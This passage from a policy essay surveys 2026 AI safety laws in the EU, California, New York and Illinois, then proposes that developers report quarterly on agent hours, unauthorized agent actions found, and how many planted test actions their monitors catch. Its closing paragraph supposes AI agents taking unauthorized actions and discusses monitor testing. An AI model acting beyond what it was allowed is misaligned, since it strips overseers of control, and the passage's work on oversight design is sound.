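The EU's enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, so it is too early to say how the AI Office will use them. New York and Illinois, like California, have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws. If the states define incidents differently, their counts of incidents won't be comparable.

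California has the best immediate chance to improve its data. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (LAist, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in September, after the year's incidents. In November, the state released its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Even OpenAI, itself a developer, wants the state to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

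New rules could require each developer to report quarterly how many hours its agents worked with and without internet access, how many unauthorized actions it found, and what share of the unauthorized actions planted as tests its monitors caught. Developers should be able to get the hours from their own logs. Planting the test actions would take more work, and someone outside the company should choose them.
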